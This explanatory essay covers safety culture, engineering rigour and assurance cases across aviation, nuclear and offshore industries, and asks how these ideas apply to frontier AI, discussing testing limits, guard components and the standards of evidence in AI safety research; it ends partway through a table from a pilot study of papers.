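# Safety culture and engineering rigour in AI development, and how assurance cases express them

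## What safety culture, rigour and assurance cases are

Safety culture, rigour and the assurance case are ideas from the engineering of systems that can kill people when they fail, such as airliners, nuclear reactors and oil platforms. Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how much attention an organisation gives to safety, especially when time or money is short. Rigour is how severely people have tested the support for a claim, including what method they used, how much it covered, how independent they were and how they dealt with doubts. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case.

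These ideas are decades old in engineering but fairly new to frontier developers, the companies (also called labs) that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their published safety policies. David Robinson's 2026 essay on safety culture is one sign that the subject is under active discussion.

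### Hazard, risk and two meanings of "safety"

A safety-critical system is one whose failure could kill people or cause serious damage to property or the environment. Feakins and colleagues conclude that frontier AI fits this definition in some deployments. For example, a model is probably safety-critical inside a hospital's prescribing software, but it is not when it helps someone write a wedding speech.

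A hazard is a condition of a system in its surroundings that could lead to harm. For an autopilot, one hazard is that the aircraft's nose pitches down when nobody has commanded it. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Engineers first try to remove the hazard altogether, then to lower the risk by making the harm less likely or less severe. Criticality is how bad the consequences would be if a system, a component or a decision turned out to be wrong, regardless of how likely that is.

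The words "in its surroundings" are important to that definition. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) insist that safety is a property of a whole system in its environment, because the harm happens in the environment and not inside the mechanism. They cite the US aviation regulator, the FAA, which certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but certifies software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether an AI model is safe until someone has said who will use it, for what, and with which other equipment.

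Engineers and AI researchers also use the word "safety" differently. In critical systems, safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, while security concerns the harm the environment may do to the system. In AI, "safety" is a broader term that covers biased answers, help given to criminals, and models that pursue goals their makers never intended. But AI companies' safety policies concentrate on catastrophes, and one influential framework that Feakins and colleagues discuss sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Bloomfield and Rushby object that international safety commitments focused on malicious users and extreme events leave out harm that starts with an ordinary fault, such as a model confidently stating a falsehood. AI safety policies can therefore miss harms that an aviation engineer would count, even though the AI sense of the word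 is broader.

### Verification, validation and rigour

Engineers verify a system by checking that they built it to its specification, and validate it by checking that they specified the right thing. A system can pass verification but fail validation, and the Boeing 737 MAX is the standard example. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. In two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, a single sensor gave false readings and the software responded as its designers had specified. The error was made earlier, by people who had not dealt with the likelihood and consequences of one faulty sensor.

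Bloomfield and Rushby say that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, and that investigators have traced all of them to failures in validation. This is a strong claim from two specialists summarising their own field. If it is roughly right, the hard part of safety engineering is working out what could go wrong. The industry already knows how to check the code, although doing so is slow and expensive. Validation also tends to grow as engineers do it. If they add a fire suppression system to an electronics bay, for example, they must then ask what happens when that system fails.

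The amount of this work needed depends on criticality. For the worst failures in civil aviation, the requirement may be that the failure is not expected to happen even once in the combined service life of all aircraft of that type. A hundred uneventful flights are good evidence that an aircraft usually works, but they provide almost no support for a claim that strong, and a hundred more would add little. A more demanding claim generally needs a different kind of evidence as well as more of it.

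### How a developer makes and releases a frontier model

A frontier developer begins with pretraining, in which it trains a very large neural network to predict the next piece of text, using much of the public internet. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives a plausible example with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions, so the developer trains it further by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, and the training procedure reinforces those that earn a high score. The score can come from human preferences, another model or, in coding and mathematics, an automatic check. Staff and outside testers then run evaluations, which test what the model can do (including dangerous things, such as helping with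 a cyberattack) and how it tends to behave. The developer compares the results with its safety framework, a company policy that names the capabilities that will lead it to add safeguards. It then publishes a system card, which describes the tests, risks and mitigations, and releases the model, usually through an app and an interface that other companies' software can call. After release, it monitors use for violations of its rules.

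No engineer specifies how the model is to arrive at its answers at any point in this sequence. Developers write documents describing the behaviour they want, but training produces the mechanism. Verification is difficult because nobody yet understands that mechanism well enough to show that the model will behave as the document describes in every circumstance. Validation is also difficult, because the developer sells the model as a component for uses the developer cannot list in advance. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the people who build the final application must do much of the hazard analysis, and that the useful question for the developer is which general claims about the model would help those people most.

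### Safety culture after Chernobyl

The term "safety culture" first appeared in a report on the Chernobyl accident, in which a reactor at the nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test on 26 April 1986. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) held a review meeting on the accident, and its International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) wrote the summary report, now known as INSAG-1. The term caught on quickly, although INSAG had left its meaning open and given no guidance on how to assess safety culture.

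Five years later, INSAG's fourth report, the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), defined safety culture as the combination of traits and attitudes in organisations and individuals which ensures that, "as an overriding priority, nuclear plant safety issues receive the attention warranted by their ...". More serious defects should therefore get more attention, though even trivial ones should get some, and safety takes priority even when this disrupts production or a schedule.

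The group divided safety culture into a framework, which managers are responsible for, and the response of the staff who work within it. Managers provide enough people and money, avoid rewarding output alone, and punish errors sparingly enough that staff have no reason to hide them. Staff bring a questioning attitude, a rigorous and prudent approach, and the habit of telling others what they find. Before starting a task, a worker asks what could go wrong and what the consequences would be. The worker also stops to think when something unexpected happens and takes no shortcuts.

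INSAG recognised that attitudes cannot be observed directly, and it expected every organisation to respond to its advice by saying that it did all this already. It therefore looked for outward signs and wrote questions whose answers an assessor could check, such as whether staff follow the procedure even when a quicker method is available. It also held that good practices are not sufficient if people carry them out mechanically. This makes an assessor's job harder, since an organisation can follow every listed practice and still lack a safety culture. Some of the suggested signs are also better evidence than others. The IAEA report treats a company's statement of safety policy as the primary indication of commitment at the top, but such a statement is easy to produce. The number of significant events at a plant, or the length of time safety equipment was out of service, would be much harder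 to fake.

Later writers have not agreed on one meaning. ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), from the reference site of the international radiation protection commission, gives the IAEA's 2016 wording, which covers protection and safety in general instead of nuclear plants only. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide from Britain's rail safety body, lists several competing definitions, including the Confederation of British Industry's "the way we do things around here". Safety culture is an achievement under INSAG's definition, so an organisation careless about safety lacks one, whereas under the Confederation's definition every organisation has a safety culture, good or bad. The Confederation's definition makes companies easier to compare but drops INSAG's insistence that safety comes first.

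### Safety cases from Windscale to Piper Alpha

The safety case is older, and it also grew out of accidents. In 1957 a reactor used for making plutonium caught fire at Windscale in north-west England. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, the fire led to the UK's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate. The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* consolidated the early law. Feakins and colleagues date the formal introduction of safety cases to that year, and *Regulatory reform*, by the consultancy Risktec, traces the concept to the 1965 Act. Today, according to ONR, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, a condition of the site licence under the Act requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

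Chemical disasters at Flixborough in England (1974) and Seveso in Italy (1976) led to similar duties for other industries on land. The safety case became famous because of the accident on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform run by Occidental. On 6 July 1988 an explosion in its gas compression module set off a series of fires that destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. The government appointed a judge, Lord Cullen, to lead a public inquiry. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, presented the findings to the UK Parliament in a statement recorded in Hansard (1990).

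Cullen found failures of communication and weak management control behind the explosion. Senior managers had been "too easily satisfied" that safety was being maintained. More of the men in the accommodation block might have survived if someone had told them to get out any way they could. Wakeham added that Occidental's permit-to-work system, which controls who may work on which equipment and when, had already broken down in an earlier accident. The company was convicted and fined for that accident but had still not fixed the system.

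Government inspectors had regularly visited Piper Alpha and found deficiencies. In the House, the opposition's Frank Dobson understood Cullen to mean that these inspections were too superficial to be of much use, while Wakeham maintained that Cullen had not questioned the inspection system in its own terms. Cullen's remedy was to shift the burden of proof to operators. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) quotes the first of his 106 recommendations, that regulations should require every operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations. The operator would have to show that its safety management was adequate, that it had the major hazards under control, and that people on board had a temporary refuge and a way to escape. A new installation could not start work until the regulator had accepted its safety case. The regulations would mostly set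 goals and leave the operator to choose how to meet them and defend that choice.

Parliament responded with the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations, which came into force on 31 May 1993. Operating an installation in UK waters without an accepted safety case would be unlawful from the end of November 1995, according to *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), a report by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Operators had to show that they had reduced the risk to personnel from major accidents to the lowest level reasonably practicable.

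The method has since spread to defence, aerospace and self-driving cars. Buhl and colleagues attribute this to dissatisfaction with rules about product design, which a company could obey without thinking through the safety of its system as a whole. Under a safety case, the system is presumed unsafe until the developer has made a convincing argument from evidence that it is safe enough. Besides listing the tests it has run, the developer must explain why those tests and their results justify that conclusion.

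### How the three ideas depend on one another

Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. Rigour is the work done to support that claim: how hard the testers tried to get such help from the model, whether they answered to the team that wanted to launch it, and what they did about odd results. Outsiders cannot see most of this work. If an evaluation gives a puzzling result three days before a launch, someone inside the company decides whether to investigate or move on, and the company's safety culture determines that choice. An assurance case sets out the work step by step so that other people can find weak or missing parts. Bloomfield and Rushby describe it as a tool for challenge as well as a support for the decision to put a system into service.

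An assurance case written in a poor safety culture can do harm. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, drew on his inquiry into a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 on board. The aircraft had been judged safe in its safety case. He called the result "paper safety" and argued that a safety case should be an aid to thinking. A careful organisation that never writes its reasoning down is less alarming, but outsiders have to trust that it is careful.

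Cullen's scheme linked safety culture to the safety case by requiring operators to demonstrate, among other things, that their safety management was adequate. Because a written description of a management system does not prove that anyone follows it, he also recommended that operators regularly audit their own practice and that the regulator review those audits.

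## How safety-critical engineering decides what evidence is enough

A manufacturer that wants to fit a new autopilot to an airliner has to work out what could go wrong with it, how unlikely each failure must be, and what evidence would show that it is that unlikely. Bloomfield and Rushby divide this work into eight steps, in a deliberately simplified account that uses an autopilot as its main example.

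### Eight steps, from the environment to the assurance case

1. Engineers describe the environment. For an autopilot this includes the aircraft, its aerodynamics, the weather, the ways its sensors fail and how often they do so, and the other systems and people involved.
2. They write system requirements, which state the effects the autopilot must have on that environment. In altitude-hold mode, for example, it must keep the aircraft within some range of a chosen height. The requirement leaves open how it does this.
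3. They analyse hazards by looking for circumstances in which the environment and the requirements could combine to cause harm, such as the nose pitching down without a command.
4. They write safety requirements. These set constraints on the system, acceptable failure rates, and rules on backup protection. In civil aviation, one such rule is that no single fault may bring about a catastrophic failure.
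5. They validate the requirements by trying to establish that these remove or reduce every hazard on the list.
6. They write a specification of how the autopilot will work. Anyone who notices a new danger at this stage reports it to the systems engineers, who may add a hazard and reopen the validation.
7. They build the autopilot and verify that both the specification and the finished product satisfy the safety requirements. The more critical the system, the more independent the verifiers must be of the developers.
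8. They assemble an assurance case, which argues that all this work justifies the top safety claim.

Engineers do not follow the steps strictly in order, and they repeat them until they stop finding new hazards. They cannot consider every possible event separately, so they often choose a worst case that covers the rest, such as the largest credible tsunami. Nuclear engineers call this a design basis event. The method depends on judging correctly what is credible.

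Hazard analysis focuses on conditions that designers can influence. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) sets out the ideas of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, who defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to an accident if it coincides with worst-case outside conditions. An autopilot's designers cannot prevent a thunderstorm, but they can try to keep the aircraft out of states in which a thunderstorm would be fatal. Leveson also holds that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. The flight-control software MCAS, for example, met its specification in both 737 MAX crashes.

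Bloomfield and Rushby trace modern aircraft accidents to failures in validation. They add that such failures may reflect mistakes in describing the environment or analysing hazards, or wider failures in the organisation. They do not blame any of these accidents on the industry's verification methods, which are surprisingly ordinary. Engineers mainly review code, run tests and use static analysis, in which a tool inspects a program without running it. They make very little use of mathematical proof.

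### The hazard that Boeing underrated

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward. The engines tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail. Boeing first intended it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, in which it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

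Civil aviation grades each failure by its worst effect and sets a target for how rare each grade must be. A "major" failure, which significantly increases the crew's workload or reduces safety margins, should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The target for a "hazardous" failure is once in ten million hours. For a "catastrophic" failure, which would normally destroy the aircraft, the target is once in a billion hours, and no single fault may be able to cause it.

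Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that this classification rested on the assumptions that pilots would recognise the resulting stabiliser movement and correct it. Boeing had tested these assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser unexpectedly. But it had not simulated the fault that would cause the movement, a false reading from the sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow. That fault also made the control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews in the two crashes had to deal with all of this while MCAS kept pushing the nose down.

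Indonesia's investigators reached a similar conclusion about the first crash, which killed 189 people. They found that Boeing had made incorrect assumptions about how the crew would respond and had not fully reviewed the combined effects in the cockpit. As a result, Boeing had judged it appropriate to rely on one sensor, and the design met the certification requirements. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the failure in a simulator and had found the result catastrophic.

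The case supports Bloomfield and Rushby's claim. More checks of the MCAS code against its specification would not have helped, but classifying an MCAS failure as catastrophic would have, because the rule against single faults would then have excluded a design that relied on one sensor. Still, the claim depends partly on how one categorizes accidents. When software follows its specification and people die, the fault counts as a requirements fault almost by definition, and a gap in the specification usually does too. The simulator tests are also a warning about evidence in general, because Boeing tested its assumption about pilots under conditions easier than the real failure.

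### How criticality sets the work

The grade engineers give a failure determines how much work the software must receive. In civil aviation, the main guidance for this is DO-178C, which assigns software a level from A to E. Each level has a list of objectives, and for some of them someone other than the item's author must check it.

| DO-178C level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
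|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Level A adds only two objectives to Level B, but it requires independent checking for twelve more objectives, so much of the extra rigour comes from who does the checking. The tests must also exercise the code more thoroughly at each higher level. Level C tests must run every statement. Level B tests must also take every decision both ways, and Level A tests must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

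IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) by how often a safety function may fail dangerously. For a function that operates continuously, SIL 1 means between 10<sup>-6</sup> and 10<sup>-5</sup> dangerous failures per hour. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 means between 10<sup>-9</sup> and 10<sup>-8</sup>. For a function that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, the standard uses failures per demand, and SIL 4 means between one failure in 100,000 demands and one in 10,000. The standard also recommends development and checking techniques for each level, with stronger recommendations at higher levels.

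The US military's standard, MIL-STD-882E, classifies software by how severe a failure would be and how much control the software has. Its rationale is that engineers can't estimate the probability of a software failure well enough to use it as they would a valve's failure rate. Software that controls a hazardous function with no chance for a person to intervene is in the most demanding control category, while software that only supplies information to a person is in a much lower one. Severity and control together give an index from 1 to 5, which determines the required "level of rigor" tasks.

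At index 1, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety-specific testing. At index 2 they may omit the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety-specific work. If a failure could be catastrophic, autonomous software falls under index 1, while software that only informs a person's decision falls under index 3. Under this scheme, a company that let a program act on its own advice would have to do more analysis, even if the program had not changed.

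### Why testing cannot reach the highest levels

If a system has probability *p* of failing in any one trial, the probability that it completes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on *p* after such a run is the value at which the run would occur only 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. When *n* is large, the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the probability of failure is no more than one in a hundred.

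If each trial is an hour of operation, supporting a claim of 10<sup>-9</sup> failures per hour requires about three billion hours without a failure. A single system would need some 340,000 years, and a thousand running in parallel would need 340. The hours count only if test conditions match those in service. If engineers change the software during the test, they cannot simply carry over the hours from the old version.

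In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli did a related calculation for a stricter target, a 10<sup>-9</sup> chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy of the system would wait an average of 10<sup>10</sup> hours, or more than 1.1 million years, to see one failure. With ten copies they would wait 114,000 years, and with ten thousand, 114 years. Such systems are usually too expensive for anyone to test more than ten copies.

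Finding and repairing faults through testing would take far too long to reach the aviation target. Butler and Finelli estimated the time needed by projecting forward the improvement seen in six experimental programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. They calculated that finding the last bug that must be repaired to meet the target would still take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program, because the later bugs cause failures so rarely that testers hardly ever encounter them. These estimates also rest on the favourable assumption that the trend continues far beyond the observed range.

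Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives one input a month in use, but testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, it would need only 16 days of testing to meet the same target. They doubted that this would often help, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input and someone must also check each answer. But the exception explains why a rarely used shutdown system is easier to test than a flight control computer. By the 3/*n* rule, 30,000 demands without a failure would support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 demands, if the test demands resembled real emergencies.

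Other specialists agree that testing can demonstrate only limited reliability. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that engineers can scientifically justify claims of only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating SIL 4 software, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, even though another part of the standard states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

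### What fills the gap

Engineers usually calculate the probability that parts will wear out or break, and try to show by other means that the design contains no serious errors. Software does not wear out, so its failures all come from design errors.

Much of the extra evidence comes from analysing the design. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, hold that people responsible for a critical system must know how it works, how it fails and why it has the properties that matter. Testing can then check that understanding, which covers far more situations than the tests do. This works only if the designers have kept the system simple enough to understand. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that formal proof is practical only when the designers have planned for it. Reliability calculations likewise need a system with few interacting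 parts, whose failures affect one another in simple ways.

A system's architecture can also support a safety claim. An aircraft can carry three computers and act on the majority vote, so that one faulty computer does no harm. If the computers sit in separate boxes with separate power supplies, engineers can reasonably assume that their hardware fails independently. They have tried to get the same benefit for software by asking separate teams to write different versions of a program from one specification.

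Butler and Finelli show how reliable the system would be if the versions failed independently. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million runs. The probability that at least two fail on the same run is then about 3 × 10<sup>-12</sup>, and at one run per second the system would have roughly a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Ordinary testing could establish the one-in-a-million figure, so the developers would seem to have reached very high reliability without much effort. Without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

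John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran the best-known test of the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 versions written and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, and they rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level. Other researchers later confirmed the result. Programmers who work separately may still find the same parts of a problem difficult. Even if the experiment had found no excess of shared failures, it would not have proved independence at the failure rates aviation needs, because two versions could share a fault so rare that a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

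Diversity is still useful. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov write in *Mitigating potential deviations* that its benefit depends on how strongly the components' failures are correlated. They cite the North American blackout of 2003, in which backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones because they were not diverse. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that a diverse second system probably makes the whole significantly safer but doesn't increase confidence in it as much, because nobody can say how much safer the whole has become.

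The rest of the evidence comes from the development process and independent checking. A record of reviewed requirements and controlled changes gives reason to think that the developers have avoided common mistakes, and it shows which version of the system the evidence applies to. Independent reviewers are less likely to overlook the same problems as the author, though the experiment with 27 programs suggests that they may still overlook some of them.

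Engineers have little direct evidence linking any of these levels to an actual failure rate. A team can meet all the Level A objectives without learning how often its software will fail. DO-178C does not convert its levels into software failure rates. IEC 61508 does pair its levels with rates, but a team that completes the recommended work has not measured the rate it achieved. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements of development, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

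If no modern aviation accident has come from a failure of verification, the process as a whole has apparently worked very well. But aviation's safety record also reflects trained pilots, maintenance and backup systems, and it cannot show which objectives contributed, because critical aircraft software goes through nearly all of them together. Experiments are unlikely to show this either. As Butler and Finelli point out, researchers can compare methods only on software that fails often enough to observe, and the ranking might be different for software that almost never fails. Integrity levels reasonably require more work where more is at stake, but the failure rates beside them are therefore better read as targets than as measured results.

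### Why learned models break the process

All the evidence described so far depends on people understanding the design, and nobody understands a learned model that well. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, this undermines steps 6 and 7, while the unknown uses of a general model undermine steps 1 to 5. Developers then have to rely on what they can observe from outside, by trying random inputs and by red-teaming, in which people attack the model to provoke bad behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby think these methods provide very low confidence.

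The problem is less severe when the model is one part of a system with a definite purpose. In their systems engineering paper, Bloomfield and Rushby describe a range that starts with a self-driving car, which uses AI for perception and conventional engineering for much else. Systems built for a particular job, such as logistics, come next, and engineers can still identify their likely harms and work out how dependable they must be. The range ends with a general language model that has a few instructions and can press buttons on a computer. People use it for almost any desk work, including programming, research and correspondence, and it is hard even to specify a correct output.

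Even with a definite purpose, designers can draw the boundary of the analysis too narrowly. In 2016 a Tesla on "Autopilot" struck a truck that was crossing a highway in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Dobbe recounts that Tesla first said neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. US investigators found that the system was neither designed nor able to identify a truck crossing its path. They also found that the car's design had allowed the driver to disengage from driving for long periods and to use the automation in ways the manufacturer had warned against. An analysis limited to the vision software could have revealed the failure to detect the truck, but it would have left out the driver's inattention, which was also part of the hazard.

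Analysts can still do hazard analysis when they know what the application is. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. In STPA, the analyst lists the people affected and what each could lose, then the conditions that might lead to each loss, then the controls that could prevent those conditions. A control might be a software check, a human supervisor or a regulation. The analyst then asks what would happen if each control action were missing, wrong, badly timed, out of order, too long or too short, and looks for possible causes of each failure.

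Hong and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help list 20 groups of people, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. One was that the chatbot might send walkers out in dangerous conditions or into ecologically sensitive areas. They designed controls for three of the 50, including a dashboard to monitor the system. When they analysed the dashboard, they realised that nothing in their plan ensured an operator would look at it, or would keep paying attention after too many alerts.

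This shows that developers can foresee some "unintended consequences" quickly and cheaply, since the model analysed all the losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars. It is weaker evidence that they would find the important ones, because the paper works through only one example. Its list of hazards also includes poor personalisation, which is far less serious than an aircraft pitching down without a command, so somebody still has to judge severity. The method also starts from a known application, which the developer of a general model does not have.

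Some AI researchers have proposed "guaranteed safe" AI, in which a verifier uses a mathematical model of the world to check a system against a formal safety specification. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome the proposal as an exception to the weak methods they see elsewhere, but they find only three of their eight steps in it: the description of the environment, the safety requirements and verification. It does not explicitly cover hazard analysis, the validation of requirements or the assurance case, which they regard as the most important and failure-prone parts. In their view, a developer could prove that a model obeys its safety specification and still repeat Boeing's mistake.

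### Guards and defence in depth

If engineers cannot understand a component well enough to trust it, they can design the system so that less depends on it. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby propose surrounding AI components with a hierarchy of less complex systems, some built and checked by conventional methods. A guard is a simple, rigorously checked component that monitors a complex one and blocks unsafe outputs. Defence in depth means using several layers of protection so that an accident requires more than one to fail.

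A guard is most useful when checking an answer is easier than producing it. Planning an efficient route for an aircraft may take a very complicated program, but a much simpler one can check that the route stays above the mountains. A guard can also work without complete information about the system it protects. Engineers can define a viability domain, a region of operation in which the system remains safe, and check only whether the system is inside it. Protection systems in nuclear plants assess the state of a reactor core from a few readings of pressure, temperature, flow and nuclear activity.

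The guard must also be able to bring the system back to a safe state when it detects danger, because detection alone doesn't prevent an accident. According to Dobbe, any controller, human or automatic, needs four things: a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to observe the state of the system, a way to change that state, and an adequate model of how the system behaves.

Engineers have to trust a guard more than the component it monitors. The example in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore uses machine learning only in a sensor, not in the guards. Using it in the guards could make their behaviour impossible to verify, and would rule out some of the traditional techniques for justifying confidence in them.

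Pairing a learned component with a guard is attractive partly because of the arithmetic. Suppose the component produces a dangerous output once in 10,000 hours, and the guard misses one dangerous output in 10,000. If the guard's misses are unrelated to how difficult the situation is, the pair lets through one dangerous output in 100 million hours. Testing can support each figure separately, but it cannot easily show that the misses are unrelated to difficulty. If the situations that confuse the component also confuse the guard, the pair might be little better than the component alone. Butler and Finelli found the same gap in the evidence for programs written by separate teams.

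Perception tasks make it particularly hard to keep AI out of the guard. A guard for a self-driving car has to detect whether someone is in the road, which conventional software cannot easily do. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the guard may then need AI of its own, and ask that it be diverse from the main system and demonstrably more reliable. That condition is demanding because the original difficulty was getting evidence about the reliability of learned components.

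Defence in depth also transfers imperfectly from nuclear power to AI. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) points out that nuclear plants can install duplicate hardware and that reactors and their accidents follow a limited number of patterns. Frontier models are software with many possible designs and ways to fail, and the failure probability of each safeguard is harder to assess. If nobody knows how strong each safeguard is, developers cannot calculate how much safety several of them provide together. The paper still regards nuclear practice as a useful source of principles.

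Bloomfield and Rushby see these difficulties as a reason to work harder on the surrounding system. They reviewed corporate and national AI safety frameworks and found no mention of guards or similar architectural protection. The frameworks relied on adjusting the model itself, for instance by fine-tuning, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to a fox guarding the henhouse. They argue that "aligning" opaque models (giving them the right goals and behaviour) is intractable, and that engineers should concentrate on using AI safely rather than making safe AI.

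Bloomfield and Rushby's argument is strongest for systems with a definite job, where someone can say what an unsafe output looks like. Software can check the height of a flight path, and even some answers that only an AI system could have produced. When a general model writes software or carries out research, it is much less clear what a guard should block, because a harmful output may look like good work. They acknowledge that correctness is hard to specify or check in such uses. External protection can limit which files and machines the model can reach, but judging its work will often require another model. The engineers would then need evidence that the second model does not fail on the same cases as the first.

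## How AI research supports its claims

Machine learning researchers usually support a new method with its score on a benchmark. A benchmark is a shared set of test problems with a fixed way of marking the answers. The researchers run their method on it and compare the average result with the published results of earlier methods. If the new score is higher, they write a paper and submit it to a conference, where a few peers review it. Other teams then try the method, often with code the researchers have released, and build on it if it works for them.

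Well-known AI benchmarks include ImageNet, which tests whether a program can recognise what is in a photograph, and GLUE, which tests language understanding. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, has a reproducibility programme that uses reporting checklists and asks authors for their code, data and training settings. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, credits these norms of benchmarking and reproducibility with making results comparable and maintaining basic credibility.

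### Why these norms suit exploration

Most new ideas in machine learning fail, and the failures usually harm nobody. If a paper wrongly reports that a training trick raises accuracy, the people who try it lose a few weeks and go back to what they used before. It therefore makes sense to publish quickly and let others find the mistakes, because spending years checking each idea would mean trying far fewer of them. A shared benchmark also lets an unknown student show that a method beats a large company's, because both are measured on the same test.

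The average is a sensible measure for this purpose. Someone choosing between two translation programs mostly wants to know which one does better on ordinary sentences, and can put up with an occasional bad translation.

The norms of AI research are not especially good at catching errors. Navaie points out that independent replications are uncommon, that researchers have little incentive to break a published result, and that authors often withhold code and data until after publication. Other teams check a popular method by using it, but ordinary use rarely exposes an error in a claim that a model will never do something.

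### What changes when the claim is about safety

According to Navaie, mainstream AI researchers try to show that a capability is present, while safety and alignment researchers have to show that a dangerous behaviour is absent. One good sonnet proves that a model can write a sonnet, but someone may still be able to get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent after it has refused a thousand times.

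The other difference is that mainstream researchers optimise average performance, while safety researchers have to put a limit on the worst case, because a few rare events may account for most of the harm. A study can address only one of the two differences. For example, a team might look hard for dangerous behaviour but report only the average success rate of its attacks, which is a poor guide to how well the best attack works.

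Suppose a developer writes 10,000 requests for dangerous help and the model refuses 9,990 of them, a pass rate of 99.9%. This result is useful for benchmarking. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 99.82% to 99.95%, so the model is clearly better than a rival that scores 99%. The result also shows that the test is nearly too easy to separate the best models.

A safety engineer would start by reading the ten failures to see how bad they were, because the average counts a vague hint and a working recipe equally. The engineer would also want to know how many such requests the model will get. At a million a day, the same rate means a thousand failures daily. An attacker who finds one request that works can repeat it and share it, so for that attacker the failure rate may be close to 100%.

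Even if a model refuses all 10,000 requests in a test, the 3/*n* rule supports only the claim that it fails no more than about three times in 10,000 on requests like those tested. Criminals may well try requests that the developer did not think of.

Navaie takes from aviation the principle that evidence should become more stringent as the possible harm becomes more severe and harder to reverse. Navaie does not propose that AI researchers adopt aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They lack the failure statistics and the well-defined list of failure modes that would make such a number meaningful. The principle seems right, but Navaie also wants researchers to treat any non-zero chance of catastrophe as unacceptable until they have analysed it exhaustively. That is stricter than aviation, which accepts a very small chance, and it is hard to reconcile with Navaie's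 view that no finite set of tests can cover everything a general model might encounter.

### A pilot study of ten papers

Navaie also asked how far published alignment research meets the higher standard. Navaie registered a plan in advance for two people to code at least 30 papers on five yes-or-no markers, but so far Navaie alone has coded ten. Four are about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences, and three are about red-teaming or safety evaluation. Two are about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network's internal parts do, and one is about robustness.

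| Marker | Share of the ten papers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 40% | 16.8–68.7% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 10% | 1.8–40.4% |
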